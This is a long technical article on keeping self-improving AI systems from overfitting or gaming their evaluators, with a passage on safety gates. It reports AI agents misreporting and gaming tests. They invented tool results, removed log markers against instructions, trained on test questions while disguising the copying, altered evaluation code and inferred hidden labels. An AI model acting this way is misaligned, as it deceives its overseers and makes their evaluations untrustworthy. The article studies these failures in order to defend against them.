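Suppose the invoice company wants to predict which invoices its suppliers will later correct. Half will need correcting, but nothing on an invoice shows which half, so every program is right about 50% of the time on new invoices. The proposer submits 100 programs that each guess by scrambling the invoice number in a different way, and sees how many of the same 500 invoices each one gets right. Some get 260 and others 240, by luck. The proposer then writes program 101, which lets the other 100 vote on each invoice. It counts the votes of programs that scored above 250 and reverses the votes of those that scored below.

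On the 500 invoices, program 101 gets about 320 right, or 64%. On new invoices it still gets 50%. Flipping a fair coin for each invoice would get at least 320 right less than once in a billion tries. A Bonferroni correction for 101 tests requires only a p-value below 0.0005, so the program passes easily.

The correction fails because a p-value is valid only for a program chosen before the test. Program 101 depends on which guesses happened to be right on these 500 invoices, and the proposer would have written a different program with another batch. In effect, the proposer chose from 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs, one for each pattern of high and low scores, and a valid correction would have to count all of them.

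A proposer can do this unintentionally. A language model that reads earlier candidates' scores and combines the changes that seemed to help does a milder version of the same thing.

### Giving the proposer less information

The main remedies date from 2015 and limit what each test reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a hidden set of tasks accessed only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst (here, the proposer) can study a separate training set freely. When the analyst asks how well an idea works, Thresholdout calculates the result on both sets. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.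 It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise provides differential privacy, a limit on how much any single task can affect the answers. For *n* hidden tasks, a budget of *B* and a noise level of σ, the privacy loss is 2*B*/(σ*n*). With 10,000 tasks, a budget of 10 and noise of about one percentage point (σ = 0.01), the loss is 0.2. Replacing one task can then change the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. This makes it hard for the analyst to build something that fits those tasks and no others. The budget is the main drawback. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows with the square of the number of hidden tasks, so a set 100 times smaller can handle only about one ten-thousandth as many.

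*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in prediction contests such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Organisers had tried rounding the scores and limiting how often teams could submit, with little theoretical guidance. The paper's algorithm, also called the Ladder, shows a team a new, rounded score only if its submission beats its previous best by a margin, and otherwise leaves the old score up. This would have stopped the voting trick from working, because in a random series of 100 scores only about five set a new record, and the proposer would have learned very little about the other 95 programs. Earlier theory had ruled out such algorithms under a similar definition of accuracy. Blum and Hardt avoid that result by requiring the leaderboard to be accurate only about each team's best submission so far.

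A contestant can still cheat the Ladder by opening several accounts and pooling the results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error within ε takes a number of tasks roughly proportional to *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts. An AI company would have the same problem if it ran ten proposers in parallel, gave each its own ladder and let them share results. It would need about ten times as many tasks as with one proposer, and halving the error would multiply that number by eight.

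### Counting every possible history

After each round, Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, gives the proposer only the promotion decision (which candidate passed, if any). The scores go into a record hidden from the proposer. The proposer can use a separate development set without limit.

Even these decisions carry some information about the selection set. Suppose the proposer writes eight candidates in each round. Each decision has nine possible outcomes, one for each candidate and one for rejecting them all, so by round 3 there are 81 possible histories. Once the proposer's random choices and development data are fixed, each history determines the next eight candidates without further reference to the selection set. In principle, someone could list all the candidates before the first test. The sign test is valid for every candidate on that list, so an ordinary correction works again if it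 covers the whole list.

With *K* candidates per round and *p* promotions before round *t*, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions happened. REUSE divides a total error budget α among the comparisons, and each one at round *t* gets

δ = α / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1) ]

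The terms *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) keep the total within α however long the run lasts. The extra factor of *K* accounts for the choice among the current candidates. By default, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the gain. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This guarantee is much stronger than PACE's, which covers only a single candidate.

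For α = 0.05 and eight candidates, the first comparison gets δ = 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or about 0.0016. By round 50, after three promotions, δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is less prohibitive than it looks, because the smallest detectable gain depends only on the logarithm of δ. For 10,000 tasks and a disagreement rate of 10%, the figures are:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | δ for each comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
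|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0016 | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 3 | 9.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 6 | 21 quadrillion | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3.4 points |

Reaching round 50 without a promotion raises the smallest detectable gain by half a point, and the three promotions add another 0.9 points. With 2,000 tasks, every figure in the last column is 2.2 times as large, so by round 50 REUSE could easily miss a gain of five points.

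Much of this strictness seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that overfits using only promotion decisions. It combines each small real improvement with a useless random change, and makes the improvement just large enough that the candidate passes only if the useless change happens to do well on the selection set. Each promotion therefore reveals a lucky change. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the lucky changes in a final candidate that passes despite being no better than the incumbent. In long runs with large selection sets, this almost always succeeds against a broad class of gates whose thresholds rise more slowly than REUSE's by a fixed factor. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every gate that uses pass/fail tasks.

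The guarantee holds only if the selection set played no part in developing the starting system. A public benchmark whose answers a language model has memorised, such as SWE-bench Verified, fails this condition. The guarantee also requires that the proposer receive nothing but the decisions. An engineer who looks at the hidden scores and then rewrites the proposer's instructions breaks the guarantee.

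### REUSE in practice

In the experiment on classifying forest cover, REUSE made no false promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 tasks or in another 30 with 10,000. Plain best-of-eight, the loosest rule in that experiment, made 75 false promotions in its 30 runs with 2,000 tasks, about 19% of its promotions. Yet its final gain was almost the same as REUSE's, at 7.04 points compared with 7.02. The worst false promotion lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and the real improvements more than made up for the losses.

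REUSE therefore had no advantage in accuracy, but it needed far fewer changes, with 3.2 promotions per run compared with 13.0. Fewer changes are better if a change can introduce a flaw that the score doesn't measure. If each promotion had the 2% risk assumed in the earlier example, the chance of introducing at least one such flaw would be 23% with 13 promotions and 6% with three. REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain from the selection set alone. The certified gain averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 tasks and 5.3 with 10,000, and the gain on held-out data exceeded the certified gain in all 60 runs.

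The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the promotion rule, because the proposers worked differently. The other rules' proposers saw scores on the selection set. REUSE's proposer developed improvements on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate only when it looked significantly better on them. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the selection set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tested one candidate on the selection set in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 tasks it made only one promotion per run, close to the 1.3 made by the Bonferroni rule, which missed most of the possible gain. Much of REUSE's progress therefore seems to come from good development data. The Bonferroni rule made no false promotions either, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories prevented any errors that a simpler strict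 rule would have allowed.

The final test did catch mistakes when the development check was weak. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any candidate that looked even slightly better. In ten runs, REUSE accepted 47 real improvements and rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent. A version without the final test made six false promotions.

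### New tasks for every candidate

A company can also avoid the problem by never reusing the tasks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test on new data. The system can use any development data to find a candidate, but then has to freeze it, set aside part of the error budget and test it on newly drawn tasks. A failed attempt also uses up its share of the budget. In one schedule, attempt *k* gets 0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.002% for the fiftieth. The formula doesn't need to account for possible histories of earlier decisions, because those decisions contain no information about tasks that haven't been drawn yet.

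With 10,000 new tasks per attempt and a disagreement rate of 10%, the fiftieth attempt could detect a gain as small as about 1.5 points. If REUSE also tested one candidate per round and had made three promotions by then, it could detect a gain as small as about 2.2 points. But 50 attempts on new data use 500,000 tasks, while REUSE uses the same 10,000.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an image classifier, with 25,000 draws for each of two attempts. The first candidate won on 3,941 and lost on 954, so it passed. The second candidate, trained from the first, had scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but in the test it won on 401 and lost on 405, and the gate rejected it. Both samples came from the same pool of about 50,000 images, so the test is valid only for accuracy on that pool. It would not reveal whether many generations of candidates had gradually come to fit the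 pool itself. Wu and colleagues treat an earlier run of 40 proposals as exploratory only, because its results do not establish that the accepted changes had passed a valid test.

Their simulations suggest that a strict budget for the whole run may not be worth the useful changes it rejects. With a mixture of useful, neutral and harmful changes, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs under the strict budget contained a false promotion, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every candidate faced an ordinary 5% test on new data. Nearly all the false promotions avoided were of changes with no effect. When the largest useful changes were fairly small, the strict budget accepted only a quarter as many useful changes as the ordinary test.

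The system may also eventually stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of promotions is finite if the error shares add up to a fixed total and each attempt can provide only a limited amount of evidence. Their bound is far too loose to predict when the last promotion will happen.

### Limiting what the system can become

Another approach restricts the range of programs that the system can reach. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the programs can label in every possible way. Suppose each program sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree *d* can produce every labelling of *d* + 1 points, but not of *d* + 2, so their VC dimension is *d* + 1. A system that keeps raising the degree whenever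 its score improves can eventually fit any 500 labels perfectly, even random ones.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a guarantee of learning for every possible distribution of tasks survives self-modification if and only if all the reachable programs, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. They propose two gates. The first admits a candidate only if it belongs to a family of programs that the company fixed before looking at the selection set and whose VC dimension is at most *K*. The second requires the candidate to beat the incumbent by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the real gain that the company wants to guarantee and ε is a limit on the error in any score:

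ε ≈ √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

Since ε covers every program in the family, the company can reuse the selection set for any number of edits, as long as it doesn't use the results to adjust the family or the thresholds. But the required lead is large. With 10,000 tasks, *K* = 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 10 points (taking the unspecified constant in the formula to be 1), so a candidate would have to lead by more than 20 points. An agent that writes arbitrary code would be much harder to cap. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say it is an open problem to find a computable cap that stays valid when several parts of a system change together. They also point out that modern neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts, so a system that doesn't meet their theorem's conditions for a guarantee may still do well.

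### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Experience with benchmarks is more encouraging than the theory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) starts from two studies published in 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

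Bertran and colleagues suspected that this is because successful methods can be described to an expert in a few words. A method that short can't contain much information about individual test examples. To check this, they had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, ranging from census data to image generation. In each of up to several hundred rounds, an agent edited a training script, trained a model and saw its score on the selection set. On all eight tasks, scores on the selection set stayed close to scores on a held-out set.

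A second agent then condensed each successful method into a note of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but no access to the selection set, tried to reproduce the result from the note. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 methods. Agents given a blank note reached only about the level of the first round, so the notes did convey the improvements.

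Bertran and colleagues also ran the search with a version of the Ladder that tells the agent only whether its model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents' results on held-out data matched or slightly beat those of agents that saw full scores. Counting the possible histories limits the error in the scores here too. With at most 50 submissions, about 14 million histories could lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 examples, the error in its score is then at most 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first improvement. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks reduced the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the improvement. The largest gap they observed was 1.9 points.

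The agents did overfit in a separate set of runs, where Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score no matter what and let them read the selection examples. For several tasks, the researchers also made the selection set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the score on the selection set was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The agents had trained on the selection examples, which is closer to deliberate cheating than to gradual overfitting. The instruction and the access changed together, so the results don't show that the instruction alone would have had this effect. Reproducing each method from a short note exposed all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, which suggests that auditors could use reproduction as a check.

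### What would reconcile the findings

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a run can include many useless steps and still end with a fairly accurate score. Bertran and colleagues checked whether the best model's score was accurate, while Sun and colleagues counted individual steps that didn't help. In the forest-cover runs with 2,000 tasks, best-of-eight overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, even though almost one promotion in five was false.

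The size of the selection set probably explains much of the remaining difference. Bertran and colleagues' main experiments used selection sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, apart from a language-modelling task with five million tokens of text. Hu and Tang reused 16 tasks and found final scores 13 to 20 points too high, though part of that was the ordinary winner's curse. Selection sets for coding agents are often closer in size to Hu and Tang's. The comparison between the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the DGM used 60 tasks, so the reassuring evidence from Bertran and colleagues comes from sets roughly 80 to 800 times as large.

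Reusing a benchmark may also do more harm when the change is to a coding agent's harness. A learning rate or a type of network takes only a few words to describe, but a harness can grow to thousands of lines, with room for special cases that suit particular tasks. Both studies were of model training rather than harness editing, so they provide no direct evidence on this.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the proposer and the promotion rule the same while varying the size of the selection set and the type of feedback (full scores, a single bit, or scores on new tasks each round). If full scores led to worse held-out results only with small sets, size would be the main cause. If they did so even with thousands of tasks, but only for long programs, the more likely explanation would be that long programs have room for special cases. Without such results, hiding the scores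 looks like a reasonable precaution, since one-bit feedback had no measurable downside for the agents. A strict error budget for the whole run has a larger downside, so it suits runs in which a false promotion could do lasting harm.

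## Stopping candidates from exploiting the evaluator

Hiding scores and testing on new tasks protect a gate against luck, but not against a candidate that scores well because the evaluator has a fault. Suppose the invoice company's script reports the share of answers that are right, but leaves out any invoice on which the program crashes. A candidate that crashes on the 200 hardest invoices and reads 290 of the other 300 correctly scores 97%. The incumbent never crashes and reads 412 of the 500 correctly, so it scores 82%. The gate therefore promotes the candidate, even though it reads only 58% of the 500 invoices correctly.

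Overfitting relies on chance features of the test data, so the gain disappears on a new batch, as it did for program 101 and its 100 random guessers. Reward hacking raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, usually by exploiting a fault in how the evaluator produces the score. That gain persists on new tasks as long as the same evaluator scores them. On 10,000 new invoices, the crashing program would again score about 97%, and the larger sample would make its lead more statistically significant.

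### The missing markers

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their language model. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text, without calling the tool. One log contained a made-up result showing six passed tests, though none had been run. Sakana AI notes that such invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

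Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix this fault. To detect it automatically, they had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log free of imitated calls and, only if the log was clean, a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The maximum average score was therefore 2.

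In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging to better detect imitated calls, then tried ways to eliminate them, such as deleting any tool result without a real call behind it. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had changed the log format and removed the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could keep inventing tool results without the check detecting them. A gate based on the score would have promoted agent 114 over agent 96.

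Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found this kind of exploit more often when the agents could read the code, so hiding it seems to have helped. But the check also relied on the markers, and the agents could edit the file containing the code that wrote them. The score therefore depended on evidence that the candidate produced, as it does when a proposer writes its own tests. Moving the logging outside the candidate would have closed this route. The paper suggests exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

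Sakana AI says the exploit was easy to catch because there was a record of every change. Reading two changes takes little time, but few companies would read hundreds from an automated search as carefully.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

AlphaEvolve already has a stricter separation, because it cannot modify the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Reward hacking was still a frequent failure. One program left the evaluator's code intact but defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length, so the evaluator relied on an object that the candidate had built.

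The interface includes a critique agent that checks each new experiment for known patterns of reward hacking before the search starts. It caught many common ones, but others kept appearing during the search. One mathematician said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users responded by launching a short exploratory run, seeing what went wrong and restarting with a better evaluation. The study draws mainly on interviews and messages and does not compare how often reward hacking occurred with and without the critique agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

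To isolate the candidate properly, the invoice company would run it on a machine that holds the invoices but not the correct amounts. The candidate would return a plain list of 500 numbers. A second machine, which the candidate cannot reach, would hold the correct amounts and the scoring script, count any missing number as wrong and keep the logs. This prevents a candidate from reading the answers, editing the script, redefining a list or gaining from a crash. It takes some engineering, but much less work than auditing every candidate by hand.

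Isolation doesn't help if the tests are too narrow. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search on ten computer systems problems. One was load balancing for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of text. A load balancer copies the busiest experts and spreads the copies across GPUs. The evaluator gave equal weight to how evenly the balancer spread the load and how fast it ran. The best evolved program spread the load about as evenly as a frontier lab's unpublished version and ran 13 times as fast (1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5).

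A program can also gain speed by skipping work that matters only outside the test conditions. *AIChilles* (2026), which looks for hidden weaknesses in AI-evolved programs, examined other evolved load balancers. The human-written original copies one expert at a time and recalculates the load after each copy. One evolved version calculates the load once and then makes a batch of copies. It crashes if the batch is larger than the list of available experts. Such shortcuts can also leave the busiest experts with too few copies, and the imbalance gets worse as the number of experts and layers grows.

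Cheng and colleagues warn that generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". They also argue that correctness is easy to verify in this field, since anyone can check that a load balancer schedules every task. Even if such a check is easy to write, someone has to think of it first. The transaction scheduler skipped 297 of its 300 transactions, and nobody had thought to check for that.

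### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested how far hidden answers and a remote evaluator can protect a score. In the study, AI agents worked on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

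The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. In the main task, a model has to judge which of two chat replies is better. The teacher labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a method succeeds if the student ends up better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

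If the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and all nine shared their findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the agents were free to invent methods and worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days.

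Wen and colleagues removed all the training and test labels from the agents' working environment. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. They could not edit the evaluator or simply copy the answers, but across the chat, maths and coding tasks they found other ways to raise the score:

- On maths problems, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, the most common answer was often the right one. An agent used this pattern and ignored the teacher.
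- On coding problems, agents grouped the solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues had used solutions from several models precisely to avoid a bias towards one model's style.
- Agents also ran the code against tests and read off whether it worked, which bypassed both teacher and student.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
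- Agents inferred some hidden labels from changes in the score between submissions.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Picking a lucky seed is ordinary overfitting, and it is harmful only without separate data to check the choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to detect misuse from a model's internal activity, and found that trying many seeds could produce classifiers that did better on both the validation data and a separate test set. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set.

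The patterns in the maths and coding data are harder to classify. They are real features of those datasets, so they also appear in new examples from the same source, but they are unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues also prepared test data from a different distribution, such as harder coding problems. Methods that exploited the patterns did well there too, so they would have passed a standard test for shortcuts.

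Capping the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared. A cap limits how often the agents get a score, but not how much each score reveals. The Ladder's coarse scores or REUSE's bare promotion decisions would probably have revealed less information per submission, though they would not have hidden the patterns in the data.

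The more convincing check was to test fixed methods on new data. Wen and colleagues applied two methods developed on the chat data to maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that had used the maths and coding shortcuts. So the agents had found at least one method that worked well on data they had not optimised on.

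Transfer to a production model was much weaker. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production infrastructure. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The method needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences between replies, and on the production data these were too weak. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring the preferences and suspect that a better one might help. One trial of one idea is little evidence about the others, but it shows that a high PGR on small models is not enough to justify a change to a production model. Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures accordingly kept a hidden benchmark for each one.

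### Rules that the agents knew

When a gate uses public benchmarks, an agent with internet access can often find the answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, which predicts text but has had little training in following instructions. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. It was allowed to use any data and training method it found, but not to train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or substitute another model.

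In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score across four base models and seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. Agents have since improved. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 36.5% for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version.

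In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues responded with clearer instructions and a language-model judge that inspected each run's code and data. If the judge found cheating, the run received the untrained model's score.

The agents often repeated the rules in their logs, but the judge still flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others put test questions into their scripts as supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case Claude Opus 4.6 changed the function names, apparently to make the copying less obvious. Agents also studied what the evaluation rewarded, or which questions the model failed, and wrote training data to match, which is closer to adaptive overfitting. In a separate violation,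 an agent whose training attempts had all failed submitted a finished model and admitted this in a code comment.

Some violations may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. In other runs, the same agent trained on a portion of a public dataset that was labelled "train" but contained the test questions. The resulting scores are useless whether or not the violation was deliberate. Written rules are therefore a weak defence, and enforcing them technically is safer, for example with an access key that works only for the evaluator.

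Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). The pattern is weak, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%) and no flags. The judge can also make mistakes, so the count may include false alarms and miss subtler cases.

### How one exploit spreads through a population

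A judge that inspects finished runs can keep a false score off a leaderboard. In an evolutionary search, that inspection may come too late, because many later candidates may already descend from the one that used the exploit.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* shows how this can happen in its Vesper system. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid total is about 2.636, and no total can exceed 2.88 because the circles' combined area would then exceed the square's. Without a check for exploits, some programs received scores above ten billion.

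Vesper keeps five islands of at most five programs each. It picks a parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7, and on a full island the top 20% is a single program. An exploit with the highest score therefore becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. These are edits of its code, so they tend to inherit the exploit and its score, and they can displace legitimate programs. After every 50 programs, the system copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so if copies travel both ways, the exploit can reach all five in two rounds. By then, a program that legitimately improves the score from 2.634 to 2.636 has little chance of becoming a parent.

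An absurd score is easy to notice, but an exploit that scored 2.64 would look like a new record and could spread in the same way. Sharing information speeds this up, since an agent that reads the record of earlier programs can copy the exploit without descending from the program that used it. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study could share information similarly through a forum.

Vesper uses a second agent to inspect each program after scoring and keep suspected exploits out of the pool of parents. When GPT-5.2-Codex proposed the programs, the inspecting agent rejected 7.8% of them in one configuration and 16.6% in another, where agents could search the record of earlier attempts. When a smaller model proposed them, it rejected none. These results fit the suspicion that stronger models produce more exploits, but they come from one task and two runs per configuration.

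The evidence that the review improved the search is weaker. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best valid total with GPT-5.2-Codex was 2.636 both with and without review. With the smaller model, the runs with review ended slightly lower, and the researchers suggest that the review used tokens that could have gone to more candidates. A limit on plausible scores was enough to clean up the results here, but few tasks have a known maximum, and such a limit would not catch the exploit that scored 2.64.

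A reviewer also has to be extremely reliable. In the configuration with the 7.8% rate, an average run contained about 26 suspected exploits. A reviewer with a 95% chance of catching each real exploit, independently of the others, would still have a 74% chance of missing at least one of 26. When an auditor finds an exploit that got through, the auditor has to check more than that program's descendants, because unrelated programs may have borrowed the trick.

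### Auditing the process and committing to a method

A reviewer needs to see how a result was produced. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI-scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on a classification task they invented. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limited legitimate scores to about 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist-v2's 20 runs reported between 97% and 100%. The system had evaluated its methods on part of the data, or on new data it had made itself, and the finished papers sometimes omitted this. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had looked at the test answers. When the highest legitimate score is known, as it was with the circles, a reviewer can easily spot results that exceed it.

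Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit projects, half of them flawed and half sound, for four kinds of methodological fault. When it read only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. An auditor like this can help people decide which projects to read closely, but it would reject too much good work if used as the gate.

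One of the four faults is choosing what to report after seeing the test results. In both The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, the component that picks the best experiment can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five experiments whose training, validation and test results all agreed on the ranking. The AI Scientist-v2 picked the best experiment 82% of the time and never the worst. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking that experiment rose from 1% to 10%.

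Withholding the test scores until the choice is final would prevent this. A developer can also require the proposer to write down its method and its measure of success before it sees any test results. None of these studies tested that requirement directly. The nearest evidence is the weak-to-strong transfer test, where freezing the methods before applying them to new datasets showed which still worked.

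Committing to ideas too early can hinder research. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and progress was much worse than when the agents developed ideas as they went along. The agents wasted compute on many ideas that sounded sensible but failed in practice. It therefore seems better to let the proposer explore freely on development data and freeze the method just before the final test, which should use data from a different source. The written plan should also fix the number of random seeds and how to combine their results, since otherwise the proposer can still report only the luckiest run.

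## Testing for safety properties that the score leaves out

Suppose a new invoice reader gets 450 of the 500 invoices right and does equally well on a fresh batch. It never saw the answers or exploited a fault in the scoring script, so the gain is real. But it does this by uploading every scan to a free text-recognition website, which exposes the suppliers' bank details. The script only counts correct amounts, so it cannot detect the uploads.

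Selecting for capability alone can favour unsafe candidates, because some safeguards lower the score. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a file, or refuses a doubtful request, may finish fewer test tasks than one that goes ahead. A company therefore has to test safety as well, and decide how the results affect a candidate's promotion.

### Score, minimum or veto

The company can include safety in the score, set a separate minimum for safety, or veto any candidate that causes harm that the incumbent did not. Suppose it gives an office agent ordinary tasks and 200 safety tests, such as requests to reveal a supplier's bank details. The score is 0.7 times the percentage of tasks completed plus 0.3 times the percentage of safety tests passed. To meet the separate minimum, the agent must pass at least 190 safety tests.

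| | Tasks completed | Safety tests passed | New safety failures | Weighted score | Beats incumbent's weighted score? | Meets the minimum? | Survives the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 196 (98%) | | 71.4 | | | |
| Candidate A | 80% | 120 (60%) | 76 | 74.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Candidate B | 70% | 192 (96%) | 6 | 77.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Candidate C | 66% | 196 (98%) | 0 | 75.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

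With these weights, each extra point of task completion makes up for 2.3 points of safety, so A can fail 80 safety tests and still beat the incumbent. Giving safety more weight increases the task completion needed to offset those failures, but still allows the trade. With equal weights, A would lose, but a candidate with A's safety record that completed every task would beat the incumbent by 80 points to 79. A separate minimum safety score prevents this, because A would fail it no matter how many tasks it completed.

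B still meets the minimum. It fixes two of the incumbent's four safety failures but introduces six new ones, which only the veto catches. The veto is harder to apply when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If an equally safe candidate has a 0.5% chance of failing each of the 196 tests that the incumbent passed, it has about a 63% chance of at least one new failure. The company therefore has to run both agents several times on each test and compare how often they fail. SAGE's cap on broken tasks is a looser version of the veto.

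A gate can combine a minimum with a veto. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system in which every release must meet the same fixed safety requirements and pass all the earlier tests again. The most important requirement is that no action takes effect unless a control component has issued a permit for that specific action. The system can tighten its own policy automatically, but a person has to approve any loosening. In one experiment, self-improvement raised a small model's held-out accuracy from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

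Soni also tested the checker by giving it deliberately broken versions of the system, including one that let actions bypass the control component. The checker caught every one. Any company can run a similar test by planting an unsafe candidate and seeing whether the gate rejects it. However, the permit rule guarantees only that the control component approved each action, not that the approval was wise.

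### Safety losses behind rising scores

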